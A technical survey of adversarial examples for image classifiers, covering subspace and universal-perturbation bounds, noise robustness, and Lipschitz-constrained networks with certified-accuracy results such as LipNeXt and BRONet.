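At zero alignment, a linear score does not change within V. In the preprint, Dohmatob and colleagues claimed that, under the same condition, no step within V can bring any input closer to the boundary. The published version limits this claim to convex scores. The broader claim fails for the non-convex score 1 + x₁ − x₂². At the origin its gradient is (1, 0), so the vertical direction has zero alignment, but a vertical step of length 1 reaches the boundary.

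Dohmatob and colleagues call V adversarially viable with parameters α and δ if the alignment is at least α with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability is over the inputs and, if V is random, also over the choice of V. In the random case, their theorems bound the fooling rate averaged over V.

### The bound and its proof

Their main theorem assumes that the gradient has Lipschitz constant L, that V is viable with parameters α and δ, and that g ≥ β for all but a share γ of positive inputs. If ε ≤ αβ/L, then

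average fooling rate within V ≥ P(m(X) ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ

To prove this, take an input with alignment a ≥ α and gradient size g ≥ β. Project the gradient onto V and take a step of length ε in the opposite direction. The linear approximation of the score falls by agε, and the error is at most Lε²/2, so

score after the step ≤ f − agε + Lε²/2

The limit on ε implies Lε ≤ αβ ≤ ag, so the last term is at most agε/2 and the score after the step is at most f − agε/2. This bound is zero or less if m(x) ≤ aε/2, which holds for every such input with m(x) ≤ αε/2.

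The step can fail at inputs where the alignment is below α or the gradient is below β. The theorem subtracts δ and γ to cover the worst case, where all of these inputs have small normalised margins, none has both problems and none can be fooled. If 70% of inputs have m(x) ≤ αε/2, δ is 5% and γ is 10%, the guaranteed fooling rate is 55%.

For a single input, the proof by Dohmatob and colleagues gives the earlier attack guarantee with ag in place of g. If a²g² ≥ 2Lf, then

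d_V(x) ≤ 2f/(ag + √(a²g² − 2Lf)) ≤ 2m(x)/a

The preprint gives the final bound as 2a·m(x), which would mean that worse alignment makes an attack easier. The published version corrects the bound to 2m(x)/a.

The bound requires ε ≤ αβ/L because a slope of αβ that changes at rate L can fall to zero over a distance of αβ/L. Beyond that distance the score may start to rise again, so a larger budget adds nothing to the guarantee. The fooling rate cannot fall as the budget grows, so the bound at ε = αβ/L also holds for all larger budgets.

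Dohmatob and colleagues point out that without the limit, the theorem fails for a ball. For example, the score (x₁² + x₂² − 1)/2 is positive outside the unit disc. If only horizontal changes are allowed, the input (5, 2) has an alignment of about 0.93 and a normalised margin of 2.6. Without the limit, the theorem would predict a label change within a distance of 2 × 2.6/0.93, or about 5.6. But the horizontal line through (5, 2) passes above the disc, so no horizontal change alters the label. For this score, the condition a²g² ≥ 2Lf simplifies to x₂² ≤ 1, which holds exactly when the horizontal line through the input meets the disc.

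### Random subspaces

If V is a random k-dimensional subspace, its squared alignment with any fixed gradient averages k/n. For images with 784 pixels and k = 49, the average is 1/16, so the alignment is about 0.25. The alignment varies little, exceeding 0.2 for about 98% of random subspaces. At an alignment of 0.25, the guaranteed budget is 2m(x)/0.25 = 8m(x), compared with 2m(x) if the attacker can change the image in any direction.

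The restriction also leaves fewer inputs with any guarantee, because the condition a²g² ≥ 2Lf multiplies g² by the square of the alignment a. The table shows this for images with 784 pixels. Its last column gives the largest L that allows a guarantee at an input with f = 1 and g = 5.

| Dimensions of V | Typical alignment | Guaranteed budget | Largest L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1 | 2m(x) | 12.5 |
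| 196 | 0.5 | 4m(x) | 3.1 |
| 49 | 0.25 | 8m(x) | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.036 | 56m(x) | 0.016 |

In the network that Entesari and colleagues trained for low curvature, only about one in seven correctly classified images met the condition for the full input space. In a 49-dimensional subspace, the ratio 2Lf/g² would have to be sixteen times smaller, and far fewer images could meet that stricter condition.

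For a linear classifier there is no such condition, and small random subspaces are enough for an attack even in high dimensions. Suppose that n = 10,000, the inputs are standard normal vectors, which have length about 100, and the boundary passes through the origin. A random 100-dimensional subspace has an alignment of about 0.1, so an attacker with a budget of 10 can reach the boundary from all inputs within 1 of it, which is 68% of the positive inputs. In the full space, a budget of 1 would achieve the same.

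### Directions that many gradients share

An attacker who knows the gradients at some inputs can choose a better subspace. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single small change, called a universal perturbation, can make a network mislabel most of the many images it is added to. Khrulkov and Oseledets later found effective universal perturbations by looking for directions that the gradients at many inputs have in common. Dohmatob and colleagues explain why this method works.

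Let u be the gradient at a random positive input, rescaled to length 1. The average of the matrices uuᵀ has eigenvalues that add up to 1. If V is spanned by the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues, the average squared alignment of V with the gradients equals the sum of these eigenvalues, s. Since squared alignment is never above 1, its average can be high only if most inputs are well aligned. If a share q of inputs has an alignment below α, the average is at most 1 − q + qα², and hence

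q ≤ (1 − s)/(1 − α²)

This upper bound on q can serve as the failure probability δ. For example, if ten eigenvectors account for 90% of the total, at least 87% of inputs have an alignment of 0.5 or more with the subspace those eigenvectors span. For 784-pixel images, a random subspace would need about 196 dimensions to reach a typical alignment of 0.5.

For a universal perturbation, k is 1, so the guarantee is strong only if the largest eigenvalue is a large share of the total. Dohmatob and colleagues observed that it was much larger than the others in their networks and concluded that its eigenvector is viable, but that gap alone does not make the guarantee strong. If the largest eigenvalue is 0.1 of the total and the other 783 are equal, it is 87 times as large as each of them, yet the theorem guarantees an alignment of at least 0.2 for only about 6% of inputs.

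In the experiments, the average gradient direction was also subtracted before the eigenvectors were computed. The theorem still holds for the resulting matrix, but its bound can be much weaker. For a linear classifier, all gradients point in the same direction, so subtracting their average leaves a matrix of zeros, from which the perfect universal direction can't be recovered.

A one-dimensional subspace also contains two opposite directions, and some inputs may require one and some the other. Under the definition of the fooling rate within V, the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each input, whereas a universal perturbation has to be the same for all. But the proof above uses a step of the same length, ε, for every input, so one of the two opposite steps fools at least half of the inputs that the theorem covers.

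### Universal perturbations without gradients

In the preprint, Dohmatob and colleagues also derived universal perturbations from the shape of the decision region. Suppose that the positive region is the unit ball and that inputs are spread uniformly over it. If we move every input by the same vector of length ε, the inputs that stay in the ball are those that started in its overlap with a shifted copy. This overlap fits into a ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4), so it contains at most a share (1 − ε²/4)^(n/2) of the inputs. For n = 784 and ε = 0.2, this share is about 2%, so moving all inputs by this distance in any one direction fools at least 98% of them.

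The result also extends to every closed and bounded region, with a weaker constant. Averaged over random shifts of limited size, no region overlaps its shifted copies more than a ball of the same volume does. For any other region, some shift must therefore work about as well as one does for the ball.

The published version leaves out these theorems, although its conclusion still mentions them. They assume that inputs are spread uniformly over the region, which in high dimensions puts almost all of them near its edge. If the images in a class cluster deep inside the region, a small shift may fool none of them. Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that a density with a positive lower bound throughout the region would be enough, but that condition would also exclude such clusters.

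### How much the theorem can underestimate

For convex scores, Dohmatob and colleagues prove an upper bound on the fooling rate that nearly matches their lower bound. A convex score never drops below its linear approximation. The approximation falls by at most ag per unit of distance within V, so d_V(x) is at least m(x)/a. If the alignment is at most α at every positive input, the fooling rate at ε is therefore at most P(m(X) ≤ αε).

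The lower bound has αε/2 in place of αε. If the alignment is the same at all inputs and δ and γ are zero, the two bounds differ only by a factor of 2 in the budget ε. If ε is also within its limit, the true fooling rate at ε lies between P(m(X) ≤ αε/2) and P(m(X) ≤ αε).

The published proof of the upper bound assumes that the shortest change within V points straight against the projected gradient, which is not always true. For example, with the score (x₁² + 4x₂² − 1)/2, the line through (2, 1) along the gradient misses the ellipse where the score is negative. The theorem is still correct, because the argument from the linear approximation does not need this assumption.

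A ball shows how the factor of 2 arises. Outside a ball of radius r, with the score (‖x‖² − r²)/2, the normalised margin is

m(x) = (‖x‖ − r)(1 + r/‖x‖)/2

The distance to the ball is ‖x‖ − r, so m(x) is between half the distance and the full distance. The guaranteed budget 2m(x) is then between one and two times the distance. The preprint omits the division by 2 and concludes that m(x) itself is between one and two times the distance.

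For a linear score, the true distance within V is m(x)/a, so the budget in the theorem is twice what is necessary. The theorem as stated therefore gives the linear result only with an extra factor of 2, although Dohmatob and colleagues present that result as a special case. The formula with the square root gives the exact value because L = 0.

### Nearly constant gradients

Their second theorem avoids this factor and also covers scores without a finite L. It assumes that within radius R of any input the gradient changes by at most θ. A step within V against the projected gradient then lowers the score at a rate of at least ag − θ. If a ≥ α and g ≥ β, this rate is at least g(α − θ/β). So if α > θ/β and ε ≤ R,

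average fooling rate within V ≥ P(m(X) ≤ (α − θ/β)ε) − δ − γ

With θ = 0, this is exact for a linear score if V is the line along its gradient. The preprint has 1 − θ/(αβ) in place of α − θ/β, so it is missing a factor of α. For α = 0.25 and θ/β = 0.05, the correct value is 0.2, so the attacker needs a budget of 5m(x). The preprint's value of 0.8 would reduce the budget to 1.25m(x), which is less than the 4m(x) that even a linear score requires at this alignment.

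Dohmatob and colleagues apply the theorem to wide ReLU networks whose hidden layers keep their random initial weights and whose output layer may be trained. They use the results of Bartlett and colleagues to show that θ/β is small for such networks. If the output layer is also random and the alignment with V has a fixed positive lower bound, V contains adversarial changes about √n times shorter than the input.

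They also cover lazily trained networks with one hidden layer, based on the work of Wang and colleagues. In these networks, m(x) is at most some constant c for all inputs of length √n. The published version states that a budget of c is enough to fool a share 1 − δ of the inputs. But their theorem requires a budget of c/(α − θ/β), which is larger than c because the alignment cannot exceed 1. This budget must also be at most R, so the result depends on constants whose sizes the proof does not specify.

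### Tests on ReLU networks

The experiments used three kinds of ReLU network. Two had 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units; one of these had random weights throughout, and the other had a trained output layer. Dohmatob and colleagues tested both on standard normal inputs, each labeled according to a single coordinate. The third was LeNet, a small convolutional network, fully trained to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 and 8.

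For each network, they ran PGD within random subspaces of various dimensions and compared the share of fooled inputs with their lower bound. The measured share was never below the bound. They also computed the main shared gradient direction from 1,000 inputs and used it as a universal perturbation on other inputs, with the same result. The bound also held for a LeNet trained on adversarial examples, which was slightly harder to fool, and for a residual network on CIFAR-10.

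PGD can miss adversarial examples, so the true fooling rates may be higher than the measured ones. According to the paper's introduction, the bounds are close to the actual fooling rates, but according to an appendix, they may be too conservative to give exact estimates for random subspaces of neural networks.

Dohmatob and colleagues calculated the numbers in these tests from the second theorem with θ = 0 and R = ∞. Those values are correct only for a score that is linear everywhere, and ReLU networks are only piecewise linear, so the numbers are not guaranteed bounds. The theorem for Lipschitz gradients does not apply either, because ReLU networks have no finite L. The tests therefore show that a linear approximation did not overestimate the vulnerability of these networks, which is evidence that their gradients change little on the way to the boundary.

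The same calculation can fail badly for other scores. The score (‖x‖² + 1)/2 is positive everywhere, so no input can be fooled. But m(x) is finite at every input except the origin, so with θ = 0 and a large enough budget, the formula would predict that almost all inputs can be fooled.

A guaranteed bound requires a proven value of L or θ. The low-curvature network of Entesari and colleagues had a proven L, and the attack guarantees show that a budget of 36/255 is enough to fool it on at least 11% of the test images it classifies correctly. Dohmatob and colleagues say they cannot yet extend their theory beyond lazy training to fully trained networks in general.

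### Why random noise rarely reaches the boundary

An attacker restricted to a random subspace can do better than a random change, because the attacker can still choose the best direction within the subspace. For 784-pixel images and a 49-dimensional random subspace, that direction has an alignment of about 1/4. A single random direction has an alignment of about 1/28, and half of all random directions lead away from the boundary.

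Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied how often random changes cross a boundary that a directed change can easily reach. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the input, and we draw a change uniformly from a ball of radius r ≥ d. They prove that the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

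½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁹¹ when the ball's radius is twice the size of the smallest adversarial change. Even when the radius is ten times that size, the probability is only about one in ten million.

Sutton and colleagues compared this with trained networks. For each image on which a gradient-based attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random changes and checked whether any caused a misclassification. These changes were up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the smallest adversarial change they had found. For the first three datasets, which include traffic signs (GTSRB), they trained separate networks for pairs of classes, and the table gives the median over several pairs. The ImageNet networks distinguish 1,000 classes. All values are for images not used in training.

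| Dataset | Fooled by attack | Noise, 2 times | Noise, 5 times | Noise, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

The noise columns give percentages of the images on which the attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the attack succeeded on 90% of images, but 2,000 random changes, up to five times as large as the attack's, found a misclassification for only 2.6% of that 90%.

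The results agree with the theory in direction but not in size. If the boundary near a CIFAR-10 image is flat, the chance that any of 2,000 random changes crosses it is at most 0.02%, even when the changes are up to ten times the distance to the boundary. The measured rate was 41%. This may be because the attack did not find the smallest adversarial change. If the true distance were half as large, each random change could have up to about a 1% chance of crossing the boundary. The boundaries may also be curved. On Fashion-MNIST, which has only 784 coordinates, about one in 400 random changes of this size would cross a flat boundary, so random changes should have caused a misclassification for almost every image. They did so for only 57%.

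Sutton and colleagues also present a model in which a classifier is accurate, robust to noise and easy to attack. The two classes each fill a unit ball, the centres are 2c apart, and the classifier separates them with the plane halfway between. In high dimensions, almost all points of a ball lie close to any given plane through its centre, so most inputs are about c from the decision boundary.

With uniformly distributed inputs, 10,000 dimensions and c = 0.05, the classifier mislabels fewer than two inputs in a million. The balls' centres are only 0.1 apart, but in so many dimensions the balls share almost none of their volume. A directed change of length 0.1 fools the classifier on all but about two inputs in a million, while a random change of length 1 fools it on only about one in 5,000. The adversarial changes are also universal. If a change pushes one input at least 0.1 past the boundary,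 it will almost certainly fool the classifier on another random input of the same class.

A linear score for this classifier can have a gradient of size 1 everywhere. Sutton and colleagues use this to show that adversarial examples can occur without large gradients, which Szegedy and colleagues had suspected of causing them. In this model, the boundary is close to nearly all inputs because the score is small there.

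Random noise is more likely to change the label if inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. In a variant of the model, the classes are two half-balls that touch along their flat sides. In n dimensions, a typical input is about 1/√n from the boundary, and a random change has a component perpendicular to the boundary of the same order. Sutton and colleagues prove that the probability of a label change stays above a positive constant as n grows. With a fixed gap between the half-balls, the probability falls exponentially with n.

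They conclude that methods that use random noise to detect adversarial examples or defend against them may need exponentially many samples if they rely on at least one noisy copy changing its label. The certificates of Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem because they concern the smoothed classifier and become larger when all noisy copies receive the same label. In experiments on CIFAR-10, training with even large noise did not make networks significantly harder to attack, and it greatly reduced their accuracy.

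### Subspaces in later work

Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Dimensions Are Required to Find an Adversarial Example?*, extended the analysis of subspace attacks to other norms. They found that if the p-norm limits the change, the success of an attack depends on

ε(k/n)^(1/q)

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p > 1. For Euclidean changes q is 2, and the factor is √(k/n), the typical alignment of a random subspace. If the attacker can instead change every pixel by up to ε, q is 1 and the factor is k/n. With 49 of 784 dimensions, the attacker then needs 16 times the budget for the full space, compared with 4 times for Euclidean changes. The same formula follows from a simple linear model, which supports the view that networks are nearly linear over the distances that matter for attacks.

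Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that adversarial changes lie in a low-dimensional subspace. If the network is linear near an input, the smallest change that alters the predicted class points along the difference between two outputs' gradients. It therefore lies in the subspace spanned by the gradients of all outputs, which has at most as many dimensions as there are classes. This subspace can differ between inputs, so the result does not imply that a universal perturbation exists. A multi-step attack can also leave its initial subspace as the gradients change.

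Liu and colleagues also measured how attacks on 1,000 images changed the singular values of the images' colour channels. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on a dataset of bird photographs. These measurements describe the structure of the changes within individual images, so we can't infer from them whether different images share adversarial directions.

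For some trained networks, the training data determines a subspace that attackers can use. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies networks whose training inputs all lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Gradient descent changes each hidden unit's weight vector only by adding combinations of the training inputs, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the data keeps its random starting value. For example, if a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, training never changes the weights that connect it to the hidden units.

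Melamed and colleagues prove that these leftover weights give the score a large gradient perpendicular to the data, and that this gradient is larger when the data has fewer dimensions. For inputs with length of order √n, a perpendicular change whose size grows only like a power of log n is enough to alter the label. Smaller starting weights reduce the leftover weights, which makes this attack harder.

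## Networks built with a known gradient bound, 2017 to 2026

Designers can build a network from layers whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1, so they know a bound on K before training instead of estimating K afterward. The network still has to classify well under this constraint, with output margins large enough for the certificates to be useful.

### Layers that never stretch distances

Consider a layer that computes Wx + b, where W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The columns of W have length 1 and are perpendicular, so WᵀW is the identity matrix I. A square matrix with this property is orthogonal. For two inputs x and y, the vector b cancels, and the squared distance between the outputs is

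‖Wx − Wy‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖²

The layer preserves every distance, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. For example, W maps (5, 0) to (3, 4), which also has length 5. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't preserve every distance, but Luo and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant is still 1 if its matrix has perpendicular rows of length 1.

If a second layer h also has a constant of at most 1, then

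‖h(Wx + b) − h(Wy + b)‖ ≤ ‖Wx − Wy‖ = ‖x − y‖

The same step applies to every later layer, including activation functions such as ReLU, so the whole network has K ≤ 1. The bound of 1 is a convention, because rescaling the outputs does not move the decision boundary.

### From the output margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the vector of class outputs, with Lipschitz constant K, and let c be the predicted class and j a rival. If the input changes by a vector of length ε, the outputs change by some vector v of length at most Kε. The lead F_c − F_j then changes by v_c − v_j. This is the dot product of v with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most √2·Kε. The label cannot change while this is less than the lead. The runner-up has the smallest lead to overcome, so it determines the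 radius:

certificate = (top output − runner-up)/(√2·K)

With K = 1 and outputs of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the certificate is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. If we knew only that each output separately had Lipschitz constant 1, an input change of size ε could move the top two outputs by ε in opposite directions. We would then have to divide the 0.5 gap by 2, which gives 0.25.

If the network before the last layer has K = 1 and the last layer has one row of weights w_i for each class, then the lead of c over j has the constant ‖w_c − w_j‖, even if the last layer isn't orthogonal. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, use this to certify networks whose last-layer rows are only required to have length 1. In an orthogonal last layer, changing one row to recognise its class better forces changes in all the others, which they consider a serious obstacle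 when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their method raised one network's accuracy by 4.80 percentage points and its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 4.71.

### From Parseval networks to sorted activations

The Parseval networks of 2017 were an early attempt to keep weight matrices orthogonal. Training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which pulls every singular value of W towards 1. Brau and colleagues point out in their 2026 tutorial that one gradient step of the right size on this penalty is the same as one step of an older algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. The step replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, so a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999 over four steps.

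During training, each update for the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few corrective steps, so the matrices are only nearly orthogonal. If each of 100 layers has a norm of 1.01, their product bounds K by about 2.7, so K ≤ 1 is no longer guaranteed.

Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value enforces the limit, but the other singular values may be far below 1. These small values make deep networks hard to train, as Singla and colleagues explain, citing work by Anil, Lucas and Grosse. Training passes gradients backwards from the outputs through the layers. A layer with constant 1 can't lengthen a gradient, so no layer can make up for those that shorten it. If each of 20 layers shortens the gradient by 20%, only about 1% of its length reaches the first layer.

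Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss in the linear layers, but ReLU still discards the gradient of every inactive unit. Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, an activation function that divides the units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and turns (1, 3) into (3, 1). Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of gradients.

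For example, a MaxMin network with one hidden layer can compute abs(x) when the weights of each layer have norm at most 1. Under the same limit, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute abs(x)/2 but no larger multiple of abs(x), because it has to divide its weights between positive and negative inputs. With MaxMin, the first layer can map x to (x/√2, −x/√2). Sorting gives (abs(x)/√2, −abs(x)/√2), and the output weights (1/√2, −1/√2) turn this into abs(x). Both layers have norm 1, and the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at x = 0.

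Singla and colleagues generalise MaxMin using a unit vector v that the network can learn. Their activation leaves a vector z unchanged if v·z > 0 and otherwise reflects it in the hyperplane perpendicular to v. With v = (1/√2, −1/√2), the activation swaps the two coordinates of z whenever the second is larger, as MaxMin does.

### Orthogonal convolutions

A convolution applies the same small set of weights, called its kernel, at every position. Written as a matrix, it is very large and repeats these weights in a pattern that most methods of making a matrix orthogonal would destroy. From about 2019, researchers found ways to compute orthogonal convolutions from parameters that training can change freely.

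One method uses the Cayley transform, which turns any matrix A with Aᵀ = −A into the orthogonal matrix (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). If A has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), the result is a rotation for every t, so training can adjust t without constraint. Setting t = 0.5 gives the matrix W from the first example. To apply this to a convolution, Trockman and Kolter (2021) use a Fourier transform, which splits the convolution into one small matrix per frequency. They make each matrix orthogonal and then transform back.

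SOC takes the exponential of a convolution whose matrix A satisfies Aᵀ = −A, and approximates it with the first terms of its series. AOL only rescales the weights so that each layer's norm is at most 1, but its layers become nearly orthogonal during training. BRONet (2025) uses the matrix I − 2P, where P projects onto a learned subspace. Multiplying by this matrix reverses vectors in the subspace and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged, so it preserves lengths.

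SLL and a related design, CPL, add the layer's input to its output. The CPL layer computes

x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)/‖W‖²

In one dimension with W = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −abs(x). Adding the input means the slope can have size 1 on both sides of zero, even with ReLU.

### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses no convolutions. It proves that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1. For example, a kernel with two entries, a and b, turns a row of zeros with a single 1 into the values a and b, so a² + b² must be 1. It turns two neighbouring 1s into a, a + b and b, whose squares must add up to 2. Expanding this sum gives 2(a² + b²) + 2ab = 2, so ab = 0 and one of the entries is zero.

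Such a convolution only shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts to combine information from neighbouring positions. Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one position in different directions, and multiplies by the transposed matrix. It then multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix and applies an activation that takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. All these operations preserve gradient lengths.

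The training method also differs in that it updates each orthogonal matrix directly instead of computing it from free parameters. Each update multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal matrix close to the identity I. This second matrix is the exponential of a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, and because A is small, a few terms of the exponential's power series are usually enough to compute it. Once per pass through the training data, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors. An update needs at most five additional matrix multiplications, and Hu and colleagues trained networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

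### Certified accuracy by dataset and radius

The first table gives the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues report for Euclidean changes. It also includes LiResNet, a residual network that estimates the constants of its blocks during training and penalises their product, instead of fixing K in advance.

| Network | Parameters | No attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
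| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

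Newer networks classify more images correctly without an attack and certify more at the smallest radius, but AOL and SLL certify the most at 108/255. The larger LipNeXt certifies fewer images than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

On datasets with more classes, the larger LipNeXt outperforms BRONet at every radius tested. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

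| Dataset | Network | No attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

For the full ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters certified 41.2% of images, compared with 37.6% for a BRONet with 86 million. BRONet reached 40.7% with additional training images from a generative model, which LipNeXt did not use. At radius 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4% and LiResNet 14.2%, but LiResNet had only 51 million parameters.

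Making LipNeXt larger raises its certified accuracy, but width helps more than depth. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a width of 2,048 channels, going from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

On CIFAR-10, adding generated images to the training data raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%. With these images, seven ways of limiting K all gave between 76.4% and 78.3%. The Cayley method reached 77.7%, compared with 61.4% for the smaller network in the first table. Most of the progress since 2021 therefore seems to come from larger networks, better training and more data, not from the formula that makes the layers orthogonal. LipNeXt, with 512 million parameters and generated images, reached 92.7% accuracy without an attack and 81.7%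 certified accuracy at 36/255.

### Why training must enlarge the margin

Brau and colleagues illustrate the role of K with a single CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56, a residual network with 56 layers, classifies it with an output margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with K = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which corresponds to a margin of 0.24 × √2, or 0.34. Although the ordinary network's margin is 30 times as large, its distance to the boundary is less than a third of the K = 1 network's certified radius. The ordinary network's margin falls by about 146 per unit of distance on average on the way to the boundary, while the K = 1 network's margin can fall by at most 1.41 per unit.

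Certified radii can be small even when the gradient bound K is known. A network with K = 1 and a margin of 0.001 has a certified radius of 0.0007. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, falls as the margin grows, but Singla and colleagues point out that its gradient shrinks once the loss is small, even if the network could still increase the margin.

One remedy is a margin loss,

max(0, √2·Kε − M)

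where M is the lead of the true class over its strongest rival and ε is the target radius. The loss is zero exactly when the image is correctly classified with a certificate of at least ε. With K = 1, ε = 0.5 and outputs of 2.0 for the true class and 1.5 for the only rival, the required lead is 0.71 and the actual lead is 0.5, so the loss is 0.21. Once the lead reaches 0.71, this image no longer affects training.

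GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, adds an extra class for "not certified". The extra class's output is the runner-up's output plus √2·Kε. The network certifies an input at radius ε exactly when the top class beats the extra class. In the example, the extra output is 1.5 + 0.71 = 2.21, which exceeds the top class's 2.0, so the network abstains. Training uses cross-entropy on all outputs, including the extra one. This raises the loss in the example from 0.47 to 1.04, and the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, even after the image is certified. K is a layer product, which training can also reduce.

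Other losses change which images most affect training. Singla and colleagues subtract a multiple of the certificate from cross-entropy, but only for correctly classified images, because including misclassified images left the certificates of the correctly classified ones too small. Subtracting this term raised one network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 by 5.81 points and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.29 points. BRONet's loss gives less weight to images whose margins are already well above the target.

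Dividing the outputs by a temperature before computing cross-entropy also matters when K is 1, because leads are small. A lead of 0.34 over a single rival gives the correct class a probability of 58% at a temperature of 1 and 80% at a temperature of 0.25. Training at a higher temperature therefore keeps increasing the margin for longer. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature increases certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

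### Training on the distance itself

A loss based on the output margin treats all rival classes alike, even though the lead over some may change faster than the lead over others. In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) instead use a separate bound K_j on how fast each lead can change, as Hein and Andriushchenko did. The certified radius is the smallest ratio of a lead to its K_j. For correctly classified images only, training adds a penalty that grows as this radius shrinks.

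The minimum depends on only one rival and has kinks, so they replace the ratios r_j with the smooth expression

−(1/t) log Σ exp(−t·r_j)

This value never exceeds the smallest ratio, so it is also a valid certificate. With ratios of 0.3 and 0.5 and t = 10, it is 0.287. A small increase in the first ratio raises the value about seven times as much as the same increase in the second, so training concentrates on the nearest rival but still gives the other some weight.

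K is not fixed in this method, so the bounds must be close to the true constants. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore replace the layer product with a tighter bound, of the kind Entesari and colleagues also use. The table shows average bounds on the pairwise constants for networks trained with this method. The columns marked √2·K use one constant for the whole output vector, and the others use a separate bound for each pair of classes.

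| Dataset | Layer product, √2·K | Layer product, by pair | New bound, √2·K | New bound, by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,760 | 266 | 420 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 140 | 94 | 23 | 11 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2,057 | 314 | 60 | 9.5 |

For the same MNIST network and the same lead, a typical certificate is about 43 times as large in the last column as in the first. The method takes a lot of computation for very deep networks or many classes, because it needs more matrix norms per layer and a bound for every pair of classes.

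### Scores that equal the boundary distance

A score with K = 1 may have a gradient norm below 1, and its certificate is then smaller than the distance to the boundary. If the gradient norm is exactly 1, the bounds d ≥ f/K and d ≤ f/β both apply with K = β = 1, so d = f. The proofs of these bounds use the gradient only in the ball of radius f(x) around the input x, so the score equals the boundary distance at x if it is smooth and has gradient norm 1 throughout that ball.

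In *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) define a signed distance classifier as one whose score equals the distance to the boundary on one side and minus that distance on the other. They prove that if a score is smooth with gradient norm 1 in an open region containing the boundary, it equals the signed distance in some neighbourhood of the boundary. For example, the score ‖x‖ − 1 has gradient norm 1 everywhere except at the origin. At a point 3 units from the origin, the score and the distance to the boundary are both 2.

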